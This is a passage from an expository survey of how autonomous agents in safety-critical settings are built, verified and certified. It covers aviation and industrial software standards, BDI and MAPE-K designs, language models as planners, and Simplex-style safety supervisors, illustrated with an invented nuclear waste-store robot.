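# Autonomous agents in safety-critical systems: software architecture, verification and regulatory approval

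## What an autonomous agent is and what certification demands of software

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of goals without a person supervising each decision. Such agents fly drones, drive cars, schedule the work of spacecraft and move robots around places where people cannot safely go. Many of these settings are safety-critical, which means that a failure could kill people, destroy valuable property or damage the environment. In most such sectors, the company or operator seeking approval, called the applicant, must give a regulator convincing evidence that the system is acceptably safe before it goes into service. Applicants have done this for ordinary control software for decades, but it is much harder for software that makes its own decisions and may change after approval.

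As an invented example, a wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store. It drives along rows of steel containers, photographs them for rust, measures radiation and returns to its charger before the battery runs low. Nobody steers it. Its software picks the next row to inspect, finds a way round a blocked aisle and decides whether to check an odd reading again. If the robot hits a stack, it may breach a container, and if it breaks down in an aisle, a person has to go in and fetch it.

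"Autonomous" means only that the system makes its own decisions and acts on them without outside supervision. "Agent" adds a balance between pursuing objectives over a long period and reacting to events as they come. A thermostat decides things too, and one could describe it as having the goal of a warm room, but the description adds nothing to what the wiring diagram already explains. For more complicated software, talk of goals and beliefs has a practical use, because an investigator often needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car that speeds because its stored speed limit is wrong has a different fault from a car that speeds because its software judged speeding the only way to avoid a crash. (The second car may have no fault at all.)

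An autonomous system also differs from an automated one in that it can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, according to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. Dstl points out that this ability is the reason to buy such a system, but also makes it hard to be confident in it.

The level of autonomy describes how much a system needs a person. A common scale extends the six-level scale for road vehicles published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At the lowest level, the operator does everything. The next three levels are systems that handle simple tasks alone, systems that assist an operator who stays in charge, and systems that take full control while the operator watches, ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator can look away during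 specified tasks but must take over on request. An aircraft autopilot is roughly at this level. Under high autonomy, the operator can leave as long as the system stays within certain circumstances, such as a given area. Under full autonomy, the system never needs a person.

The scope of autonomy is the number of functions the software handles, and it is separate from the level. A robot vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids the furniture has a narrower scope than one that also works out when to clean so as not to disturb anyone. Widening the scope can lower the level, since an added function may still need a human. The waste-store robot combines a high level with a narrow scope, which is easier to approve than most combinations.

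Regulation consists of the laws, policies and rules that a recognized authority sets for the safe design and operation of systems. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to show compliance. Certification is an independent body's determination that a particular system complies. This is a legal determination that draws on scientific evidence, but it does not prove that the system is safe. Following a standard does not guarantee certification.

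### How regulators approve conventional software

Certification usually starts from the harm a system could cause and works backwards to its code. Civil aviation has one of the most explicit versions of this procedure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out how a maker of large aircraft can comply with the agency's general rule on equipment and systems. The applicant lists the ways each function could fail, works out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people on board, and sorts the results by severity. The severity determines how often the failure may happen. For the worst class, there is a further condition that no single failure may cause the outcome.

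The strictest figure is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from the safety objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so dividing the allowance equally gives each one 10⁻⁹. Because the 100 is a round number, the 10⁻⁹ figure is a design convention rather than a measurement.

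Figures like these suit parts that wear out at a rate engineers can observe, which software does not. A software fault is a design mistake that is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Nobody has a trustworthy way to predict how often that will happen. Engineers used to deal with design mistakes by testing everything, and they still can for a simple device. For complex or highly integrated systems, the FAA says exhaustive testing is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It therefore accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for preventing mistakes and catching those that still occur, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

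The main guide to that discipline for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in January 2012. Each piece of software gets a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that this makes the effort spent on quality proportionate to the hazard.

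| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | 5 |
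| Minor | Slightly smaller margins, discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The process depends on traceability. Each high-level requirement is linked to detailed requirements, then to the lines of source code that implement them, and then to the tests and their results. The links also run in the other direction, so a line of code that traces to no requirement counts as a defect because its purpose is unknown.

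Higher levels also require tests that exercise the code more thoroughly. Suppose the waste-store robot's program contains the rule "if the battery is low or the aisle is blocked, turn back". At level C the tests must run every statement, so one test in which the robot turns back is enough. At level B each decision must come out both true and false, so the engineers add a test in which the robot carries on. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes one test with only a low battery, one with only a blocked aisle and one with neither. Level A has only slightly more objectives than level B. It differs mainly in this stricter testing and in the number of checks that someone other than the author of the work must perform.

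No one has shown that software that meets 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours. Nobody can measure that failure rate, and regulators accept the software level in its place based on engineering judgement. Even for hardware, the FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to establish that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades a protective function, such as an emergency stop, by how much risk it has to remove. Engineers estimate the risk without the function and compare it with the tolerable risk. The gap determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

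| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the robot's navigation would run it into a container once in ten years, and the site can tolerate one collision in 5,000 years. An emergency stop then has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That is a probability of 0.002, which falls within SIL 2. If the required reduction were beyond SIL 4, the site would also need another protection, such as a physical barrier.

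Here too, the probabilities cover random hardware failures, not software. For design mistakes, IEC 61508 relies on development methods that get stricter as the integrity level rises. It recommends formal methods, meaning mathematical specification and proof, at every level but the lowest. By contrast, EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, classes machine learning as "not recommended" at every integrity level.

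### Where an agent strains the method

Software certification rests on three assumptions that people seldom state: the set of hazards is finite, engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and the set stays the same for the life of the system. These assumptions are reasonable for a brake controller.

An agent increases the number of ways a hazard can arise. If the waste-store robot has 20 possible actions, it can string ten of them together in about ten trillion ways (20¹⁰), and the ladders, puddles and fallen lamps it might meet add many more possibilities. An applicant can often still list the outcomes to avoid fairly completely, because "the robot strikes a container" is one hazard however the robot gets there. But the list of causes becomes unmanageably long, and conventional analysis needs the causes in order to assign probabilities and requirements.

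Identifying everything beforehand is harder still for agents, since people buy them to cope with what the designers did not foresee. Part of the difficulty is that specifications for conventional systems rarely describe what a trained pilot or operator should do, because everyone takes professional behaviour for granted. A human inspector in the waste store would report a dripping pipe even if no document required it. If software replaces her, somebody has to write that requirement down, and nobody may think of it until a leak has flooded the aisle. Dstl describes a related weakness. In a traditional system, engineers can break a short statement of intent into precise low-level requirements, test each one and combine the results. For systems that include AI, the breakdown is much less precise and the evidence is harder to combine.

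A system's hazards can change after it is approved. A system that learns in service can acquire new behaviour that creates new hazards. Its surroundings also change. For example, the aisles in a waste store get narrower as the store fills up, though this would be a problem for a remote-controlled trolley too.

Agents meet the three assumptions to different degrees. A robot with a fixed set of plans in a locked building nearly meets all three, while a household robot that helps with medical care meets none. A regulator who insists on the assumptions as they stand will in effect confine agents to settings where very little happens, but dropping the assumptions means finding something to replace them.

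### The certified envelope and the ways a system adapts

Approval covers a system only within a certified envelope, which consists of the conditions in which the system may operate, the behaviour it may show there, and the changes it may undergo without a new approval.

The operating conditions are the most familiar part. The FAA expects equipment to work throughout the normal operating envelope in the aircraft's flight manual, and in any extension of it under emergency procedures. Developers of automated road vehicles specify an operational design domain, which is the places, weather, speeds and traffic they designed the vehicle for. For the robot, the conditions might be a dry concrete floor, working lights, aisles at least 1.5 metres wide and no people present.

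The definition of permitted behaviour for a conventional controller describes almost everything the device does. For an agent, it must set limits that leave many acceptable courses of action. The robot may inspect the rows in any order and may stop early and return to its base, but it may not touch a container or exceed walking pace near one.

Certification used to allow almost no change after approval, so the subject needed little discussion. When an applicant shows the FAA that a catastrophic failure will not occur in service, that conclusion applies to an aircraft that the maker builds to the approved design and the airline flies and maintains by approved procedures. A mechanic can replace a worn part with an identical one. An agent may change without a mechanic's involvement, so the applicant has to specify which changes the approval should cover. Adaptation, meaning any change in what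 the system does, takes four forms that require different evidence.

The mildest form of autonomy is choosing among fixed plans. Engineers wrote every plan, and the program never changes; it only selects a plan to suit the circumstances. When an inspection robot finds an aisle blocked, it switches from "inspect row six" to "try the far end", both of which were in the software when it was approved. Certification is difficult because the applicant has to show that the software selects acceptably for every combination of sensor readings, goals and half-finished plans it could reach, and there are many. But the rules are finite and readable, so an exhaustive search or a proof is possible in principle. The result holds only to the extent that the sensor readings are correct.

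Freezing a learned component, such as a neural network that recognises rust in photographs, stops its behaviour from changing, but nobody has written that behaviour down. Dstl observes that training data partially expresses the requirements, in this case through examples of pictures that do and do not show rust. DO-178C depends on tracing requirements to code, but here the trace ends in numbers that have no individual meaning. The applicant must instead measure performance on a sample of test pictures and argue that the sample resembles the pictures the robot will take in the store.

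If an agent learns or tunes itself in operation, the evidence goes out of date, because the tests cover the version that was approved and the software may have changed since. Older practice can handle small adjustments. DO-178C calls for configuration data that alters a program's behaviour to be verified along with the program or tested over the whole range of values it can take. If a robot may lengthen its braking distance by up to 30 per cent as its tyres wear, engineers can test across that range. A network that keeps retraining itself on its own photographs has no comparable range to test, so the applicant must either prove a limit on what the learning can do or check the results while the robot runs.

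An update replaces the software at a known moment, and engineers can examine the new version before anyone installs it. The difficulty is working out how much of the evidence for the old version still applies. For conventional code, engineers can use the traces to find which requirements and tests a change affects. Retraining a network on a few hundred extra pictures can change its answers on any input, including pictures it used to get right. Dstl holds that a test gives confidence only in one specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that a change to any of them means testing again. Retesting is expensive, and it conflicts with the good security practice of patching quickly and often. An operator who delays a patch until the safety tests are complete leaves a known vulnerability open in the meantime.

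## How agent control software is structured

One mature design for agent software is the BDI agent, which engineers program in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The vocabulary comes from the philosophy of human action, but a belief here is only a stored statement that the program treats as true about itself or its surroundings, such as "the main aisle is blocked". An engineer can print the full list of beliefs at any time. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now, along with the plans it has chosen to reach them.

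### One cycle of a BDI agent

Engineers write the agent's plans in advance. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold at the time, and a series of steps. A small plan library for the waste-store robot might look like this:

| Plan | Triggering event | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New goal: inspect a row | Battery not low, main aisle not blocked | Drive to the row by the main aisle; photograph the containers and measure radiation; record the row as inspected |
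| 2 | New goal: inspect a row | Battery not low, main aisle blocked, far aisle not blocked | Drive to the row by the far aisle; continue as in plan 1 |
| 3 | New goal: inspect a row | Battery not low, both aisles blocked | Report the row as unreachable; drop the goal |
| 4 | New belief: an aisle is blocked | The robot is driving along that aisle to a row | Stop; abandon the drive; set the goal of inspecting the row again |
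| 5 | New belief: the battery is low | None | Abandon any inspection; drive to the charger by the main aisle |

In a typical agent programming language, plan 1 takes two lines:

```
+!inspect(Row) : not battery_low & not blocked(main)
    <- drive(Row, main); survey(Row); +inspected(Row).
```

The "+!" marks a new goal, the condition follows the colon, and the steps follow the arrow. The last step adds a belief.

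The agent repeats one cycle for as long as it runs. Suppose an operator asks for row six. The sensor software first turns the latest readings into beliefs, here that the battery is charged and no aisle is blocked. The new goal counts as an event and matches plans 1, 2 and 3, but only plan 1's condition holds, so the agent adopts plan 1 as an intention. It then passes the first step, the drive, to the control layer, which turns a chosen action into continuous motor commands. The decision layer, which chooses goals and plans, keeps cycling while the robot moves.

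Halfway along, the laser scanner detects a ladder lying across the aisle. The widest gap is 50 cm and the robot needs 70 cm, so the sensor software adds the belief that the main aisle is blocked. This new belief is also an event, and it triggers plan 4, which makes the robot stop and again set the goal of inspecting row six. On the next cycle, plan 1's condition is false and plan 2's is true, so the robot turns round and takes the far aisle. Two general plans and one changed belief produce this detour, without any instruction written specifically for ladders on the way to row six.

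Real agents need a few more rules. If several plans apply at once, the agent has to choose one, perhaps by the order in which the engineers listed them. It may also hold several intentions and advance them in turn.

### Separating decisions from control

A designer could instead write one large program that computes wheel speeds directly from scanner readings. One reason to split it is that controlling the wheels and choosing a route need different mathematics. Holding a wheel at a steady speed involves quantities that vary continuously, and control engineers have long had good methods for that. Choosing a route involves a few yes-or-no facts. The inspection plans above depend on three of them (battery low, main aisle blocked, far aisle blocked), so an engineer can check all eight combinations by hand. If the choice depended directly on the battery voltage and a thousand laser distances,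 the engineer could not list every case.

The jobs also run on different timescales. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, put the cycle of a self-driving car at around a tenth of a second, because it has to avoid collisions, while reaching a destination may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. The car needs somewhere to store its long-term goal while these fast cycles run. Separating the layers also helps investigators after an accident. If the robot hits a container although the decision layer chose a sensible route, they know to check the control layer or the sensors.

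A drawback of this structure is that the decision layer's only information about the world is its beliefs. Sifakis and Harel describe two steps that produce these beliefs. Perception identifies objects in the sensor data, usually with neural networks, and reflection uses those objects to build a model of the surroundings and how they may change. If either step introduces an error, the decision layer plans as if the resulting false belief were true.

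Thresholds cause the simplest mistakes. If the software counts any gap under 70 cm as a blockage and the scanner reads 69 cm, then 71, then 69, the belief changes with each reading and the robot may keep switching between two routes. Engineers usually prevent this with a second, higher threshold, so that the software drops the belief only when the gap reaches, say, 80 cm. A belief can also persist after it stops being true. After someone removes the ladder, the robot will keep avoiding the main aisle until a sensor scans it again.

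Learned components add recognition errors. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop of researchers and industry practitioners, give the example of a system that detects a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. They add that the seriousness of an error depends on the situation, and that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. A true-or-false belief leaves out the network's confidence, so the plans handle a sign recognised with 60 per cent confidence in the same way as one recognised with 99 per cent. Farrell and colleagues recommend attaching a statement of assumptions, operating range and confidence to each perception component and passing it to the agent as further beliefs, though developers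 then have to write plans that use them.

Other facts never become beliefs because the software has no way to represent them. ENav, the navigation software that has driven NASA's Perseverance rover for most of its journey, builds maps from pairs of camera images and plans paths that are safe judging by the shape of the ground. But *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that ground that looks passable from its shape can still make the wheels slip. The paper presents a record of about 500 Martian days of driving that pairs the rover's observations with how it responded to the terrain.

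In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent took command of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe built to test new technology. Controllers normally send a probe a timed list of commands, but they sent the Remote Agent goals. Its planner worked out a schedule that met those goals within limits on time, power and other resources. Its executive broke each activity into commands for the ordinary flight software, checked the results, and called the planner again if it could not continue. A third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults using a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. It searched for the set of component states that best explained the commands sent and the readings received. If a sensor reported that a switch was off while the equipment behind that switch was clearly running, Livingstone could conclude that the sensor had failed.

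Engineers tested the program with simulated faults. In one, the camera appeared to be stuck on, so the executive could not switch it off as scheduled, and the planner produced a new schedule that allowed for this. A real software fault also stalled the executive during the flight. The Remote Agent's planner composed its own schedules, whereas the waste-store agent can only pick from five prewritten plans. The Remote Agent could therefore respond to trouble in many more ways, which would leave an assessor with many more responses to consider.

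### Adapting with a MAPE-K loop

Noticing that the machine's performance has changed is a separate problem from choosing what to do next. Researchers on self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings or structure as conditions change, usually describe the first problem with a loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge.

Suppose the waste-store robot's tyres wear down. The monitoring part records that stops are getting longer. The analysing part compares them with the limit stored in the shared knowledge and finds that little margin is left. The planning part picks a remedy, such as cutting the top speed from 1 to 0.7 metres per second, and the executing part sets the new speed in the control layer. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so this cut roughly halves it (0.7² = 0.49).

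Farrell and colleagues compare the two designs. MAPE-K is a reference model that sets out the parts an adaptive system needs but not how to program them, while BDI is a way of programming and running an agent. MAPE-K has an explicit monitoring stage, whereas a BDI design often leaves open where the beliefs come from. A MAPE-K loop typically sits above another system and keeps it within a safe operating range, while a BDI agent pursues goals and changes strategy when one fails. Both leave a record that an investigator can follow. The MAPE-K record is a log of each stage, and the BDI record contains the beliefs, goals and plans behind each choice, which are closer to the reasons a person would give.

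Designers can combine a BDI agent with the loop. The agent can do the analysing and planning inside the loop. In a test system for underwater pipeline inspection, for example, the agent's beliefs about how well the vehicle is performing trigger plans to reconfigure it. The agent can also sit above several loops and switch between them as the mission changes, or act as a safety supervisor over a learned controller. Alternatively, the loop can sit above the agent and change its goals, plan library or way of choosing, for instance when the battery or radio link weakens.

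Putting the loop on top needs the most care at approval. If the loop may only switch between plan libraries that engineers wrote and checked beforehand, the applicant can examine each library and each switch. If it may edit the plans, the evidence for the approved version goes out of date. Farrell and colleagues leave the formal verification of these combinations to future research, so an applicant who adopts one has no ready-made proof. They also note that other approaches, such as behaviour trees or state machines, may suit some domains better than MAPE-K or BDI.

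### Rules, and principles for breaking them

Neither design specifies what should happen when following the rules would do harm. To address this, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, split the decision layer in two, giving three layers in all. The reactions layer is the control layer, where feedback from the surroundings drives behaviour from moment to moment. Above it, the rules layer holds explicit descriptions of the behaviour required in normal operation. The principles layer holds general principles, often in order of priority, for unusual situations that no rule covers or where it may be right to break one. In aviation, the three layers correspond to the autopilot, the rules of the air, and what pilots call airmanship.

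Suppose a rule keeps the waste-store robot at least 50 cm from every container. A worker who should not have been in the store collapses, and the robot is blocking the only aisle that leads to her. To let a rescuer past, it would have to move to 40 cm from a stack of containers. The reactions layer can make that move safely, but the rules layer forbids it. A principle that ranks human life above clearance distances would permit it.

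The separation is useful because the two kinds of decision need different evidence. An assessor can check the rules layer line by line against a rulebook, but the principles layer has no rulebook, and people may disagree about its contents. Fisher and colleagues mention that under German law at the time, a driver could not exceed the speed limit even to save a life, on the argument that one may not endanger one person to save another. A car that sped for this reason would be acting illegally even if its software worked well.

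Deciding which layer should be in charge is difficult because the robot has to recognise exceptional situations using the same fallible beliefs as before. If a network misclassifies a pile of overalls as a collapsed worker, the robot breaks a safety rule unnecessarily. An applicant with a narrow system can avoid most of this problem by leaving out the principles layer and having the robot stop and call a person, which works much better in a waste store than on a motorway.

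Fisher and colleagues call their three-layer scheme a framework rather than an architecture because a different three-layer architecture for robots already exists, and because the finished software does not need a separate part for each layer. An engineer can use the framework to sort the decisions of an existing system without rebuilding it.

### Explaining decisions

A BDI agent's beliefs and plans are readable to non-programmers only if something records and presents them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design built around a "central executive", which consists of a BDI agent and an explainer component. All system information passes through the central executive. To avoid bottlenecks, two components may still communicate directly, as long as the central executive receives the same information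 at the same time. The agent makes the executive decisions, and machine learning handles narrower tasks, such as classifying images.

The worked example is also a rover in a nuclear waste store. The rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when its agent interprets the sensor data as an obstacle, so it heads for waypoint C instead. An operator asks why. The explainer has stored the sensor data, the belief that came from it and the plan that the belief triggered, so it can answer that there is an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It might add a picture of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check.

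An inspector may be more interested in which instructions the rover would reject. She asks why it can't go to waypoint X. No record of such a trip exists, so the explainer has the agent attempt the instruction as a dry run, without moving the wheels. The agent cannot carry out the plan, and the explainer reports that the map puts X closer to a storage drum than the rover is allowed to go. Engineers could test a list of forbidden instructions this way in simulation, before connecting the software to a robot. Ordinary BDI agents need changes to their reasoning cycle before they can do a dry run.

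Luckcuck and colleagues present a design but leave building it to future work. It would explain the agent's decisions well but its perception badly. "My sensors tell me there is an obstacle" accurately explains why the agent turned away, but not why a network classified a shadow as a ladder, which is a good reason to show the operator the image. A dry run tests only one instruction under one set of beliefs. If the map shows the drum in the wrong place, the rover may refuse X in the test and still drive too close to the drum.

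Little is known about which explanations help people. Two user studies cited by Luckcuck and colleagues, with 30 and 38 participants, found that people often prefer explanations that mention the system's goal. The larger study's researchers suspected that people may have liked those explanations only because they were longer and more detailed. A long explanation could be harmful in an emergency because the operator would lose time reading it.

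### Language models as planners

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text, and many current models also accept images. A language model used as a planner needs no plan library, so nobody has to foresee each request. For example, an operator could type "take another look at anything near last week's leak", and the model would write a list of places to visit. But the list may look reasonable and still be wrong, and because developers usually build in some randomness, the same request can produce a different list the next time.

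A BDI agent's explanation comes from the record of the decision itself. Asking a language model for its reasons does not provide an equivalent explanation. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) cites an argument by Thore Graepel, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, that a language model's written-out reasoning comes from the same word-by-word process as its answer. The reasoning may therefore be an explanation composed afterwards.

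Designers who use language models for consequential work tend to let the model propose a plan and have something else decide whether to carry it out. For example, human planners normally lay out the Perseverance rover's route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, but a vision-language model planned the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025 (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). JPL, the laboratory that runs the rover for NASA, used Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. The model used orbital photographs and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the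 second.

JPL says that the model created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic, the model's developer, reports in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed sand ripples that were not visible in the overhead images the model used, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. The model ran on Earth. On Mars, the rover's own navigation software steered round obstacles between the waypoints, as it does on any other drive.

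The drives show that a language model can draft a usable route when a simulator, a team of experts and separate onboard software provide checks. Two drives totalling 456 metres give very little evidence of how often such drafts would be dangerous without those checks. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that the method will halve their planning time. The method suits Mars because signals take about twenty minutes to arrive, so no one can steer the rover live. This leaves time to check each route thoroughly before the drive, which a car does not allow.

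GURU, a system that the Los Angeles company MSBAI designed for engineering and operations work, has checks built into its software. Learned models propose actions and rank them. A rules engine compares every consequential action with hard limits, and no score on other criteria can outweigh a violation. Then a validated tool, such as a physics solver or an established collision-avoidance algorithm, makes the final decision on whether to confirm the action. Most of the learned models are built for narrow tasks. The language models only translate a person's request into the system's internal language and help people review evidence.

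Grosvenor and colleagues rule out using a learned model's own confidence as the check, because a model can have high confidence in a wrong output under conditions it wasn't trained on. Using a second model to check the first one's plans is not much better if both were trained on similar data, since the second may make the same mistakes.

Their best evidence comes from setting up simulations of airflow around aircraft. On 100 unfamiliar shapes, with one attempt each, the share of simulations that converged on a solution rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent. These are a company's figures for its own product, and a failed airflow simulation wastes computer time without hurting anyone. For reactor control, the most safety-critical use they discuss, several of the mechanisms are still research targets. They also overstate the regulatory support when they say that nuclear, aviation and national-security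 guidance "now requires this pattern", because the sources they list include a gap assessment, a proposed rule, concept papers and a standard still in development.

The pattern works only as well as the tool that decides. Validated physics can predict where two satellites will be tomorrow, but no validated solver can predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. The checks also cover only the limits that someone wrote down, and they inherit any errors in the system's model of its surroundings. If the waste-store map shows a clear aisle where there is a ladder, even a flawless route checker will approve a route that hits the ladder.

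Official guidance on industrial control is stricter about language models than about other kinds of AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies from seven countries issued in December 2025, covers the computers that run physical processes such as water treatment. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they may be too unreliable and may produce plausible falsehoods. CISA and its partners find that predictive models are typically used close to the machinery, while language models are typically used in business systems, perhaps with data exported from the plant. For AI in general, they advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and to keep conventional automation or manual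 operation as a fallback.

This advice to operators has no legal force of its own. It would allow a language model to draft a maintenance schedule for an engineer to approve, but not to decide whether a pressure valve should open. A later guide from six of the same agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents specifically, but in IT environments.

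### Hand-written plans and learned planners

The five-plan library for the waste-store robot fails in at least one situation. Suppose the robot has reached row six by the far aisle, the ladder still lies across the main aisle, and the battery runs low. Plan 5 sends the robot to the charger by the main aisle. The agent's beliefs already include the blockage, so no new event occurs and plan 4 does not trigger. Plan 4 would not help even if it did, since it covers only drives to a row. The robot stops at the ladder, its battery goes flat, and someone has to go in and fetch it.

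The main advantage of hand-written plans is that an engineer who went through the eight combinations of beliefs would find this gap and could fix it by adding one plan. But each new yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, and 20 beliefs produce more than a million. Software can search that many, but it cannot supply a plan for a condition that none of the library's beliefs cover, such as a flooded floor.

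A learned planner might well have taken the far aisle without a rule for it. It might also have cut a corner close to a stack, and nobody could have predicted this by reading its code. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off between symbolic methods such as BDI, which are often easier to understand and verify, and learned methods, which usually scale better. Sifakis and Harel favour hybrids. They argue that the problem is too complex for traditional model-based engineering, and that systems which learn the whole task from sensors to steering cannot be trusted enough for critical use.

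A hybrid can use learning for perception or for planning. The central-executive design uses it for perception and keeps the decisions in readable plans, so an investigator can still find out why the robot chose an aisle. With a learned planner and a separate checker, an investigator can confirm from the records that a route broke none of the stated limits, but may not be able to tell why the planner chose it. For a locked store with two aisles and a short list of tasks, hand-written plans are probably good enough, and they are much easier to defend to a regulator. A learned planner makes more sense where writing plans by hand is the bottleneck, as on Mars, but most of the applicant's safety evidence then has to concern the checker.

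## Independent safety supervisors that can override the agent

One way to check a learned planner is to add a safety supervisor, a simpler, separate component that watches the planner and can override it. This approach is attractive because it is much easier to show that a robot will always stop in time than that it will always choose a sensible route.

Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that decides which of them drives the machine. Sha illustrates the principle with list sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. They let the fast program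 rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a short check then confirms that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

No similar check exists for a steering command, because there is often no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the resulting state instead. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the machine can safely carry out the command. The Boeing 777 works roughly this way. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

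### When the switch hands over

The supervisor has to override the agent while recovery is still possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not safe because no driver could stop the car in time.

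Let x be the robot's current state (its position and speed), u the command that the agent proposes, and T the time until the next decision. Reach(x, u, T) is the set of all states the robot could enter during that time. S is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The switching rule is:

**If Reach(x, u, T) lies entirely within S, carry out u. Otherwise, hand over to the simple controller.**

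Suppose the robot starts in S. If the switch accepts the command, every state the robot can reach before the next decision is also in S. If the switch rejects it, the simple controller takes over and keeps the robot in S. Either way, the robot is still in S at the next decision, where the same reasoning applies. The argument relies on the model that predicts the reachable states, but not on how the agent chose u, so it holds for a BDI agent, a neural network or a faulty program.

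When the waste-store robot drives towards a container, the simple controller only has to brake. Let v be the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect, and a the deceleration. During the delay the robot covers a distance of v·t. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The robot can stop in time only if its distance d from the container satisfies

**d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)**

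For example, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s and a braking deceleration of 1 m/s², covers 5 cm during the delay and 12.5 cm while braking, so the supervisor must act before the gap falls below 17.5 cm. At 1 m/s, the robot would need 60 cm. At 0.5 m/s on a wet floor that halved the deceleration, it would need 30 cm.

The formula assumes a steady speed during the delay, but the agent might be accelerating the robot. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for the whole 0.1 s, the robot reaches 0.6 m/s, covers 5.5 cm and needs another 18 cm to brake. The total is 23.5 cm, about a third more than the formula gives. The switching rule therefore covers every state the robot could reach, not just the expected one.

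Few machines have a simple formula for when the safety controller must take over. One common technique, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes, shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts, then switches to the safety controller whenever the system leaves the smaller set. Another is to compute the reachable states while the machine runs. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a vehicle switches to its safety controller if its reachable set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. The calculation assumes that the other vehicle will hold its speed and direction for a short time, so a sudden swerve would invalidate it. Computing these sets during operation also takes computing power that a small machine may lack. *Context-dependent Runtime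 Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that conditions worked out in advance take very little computation to check but can be overcautious.

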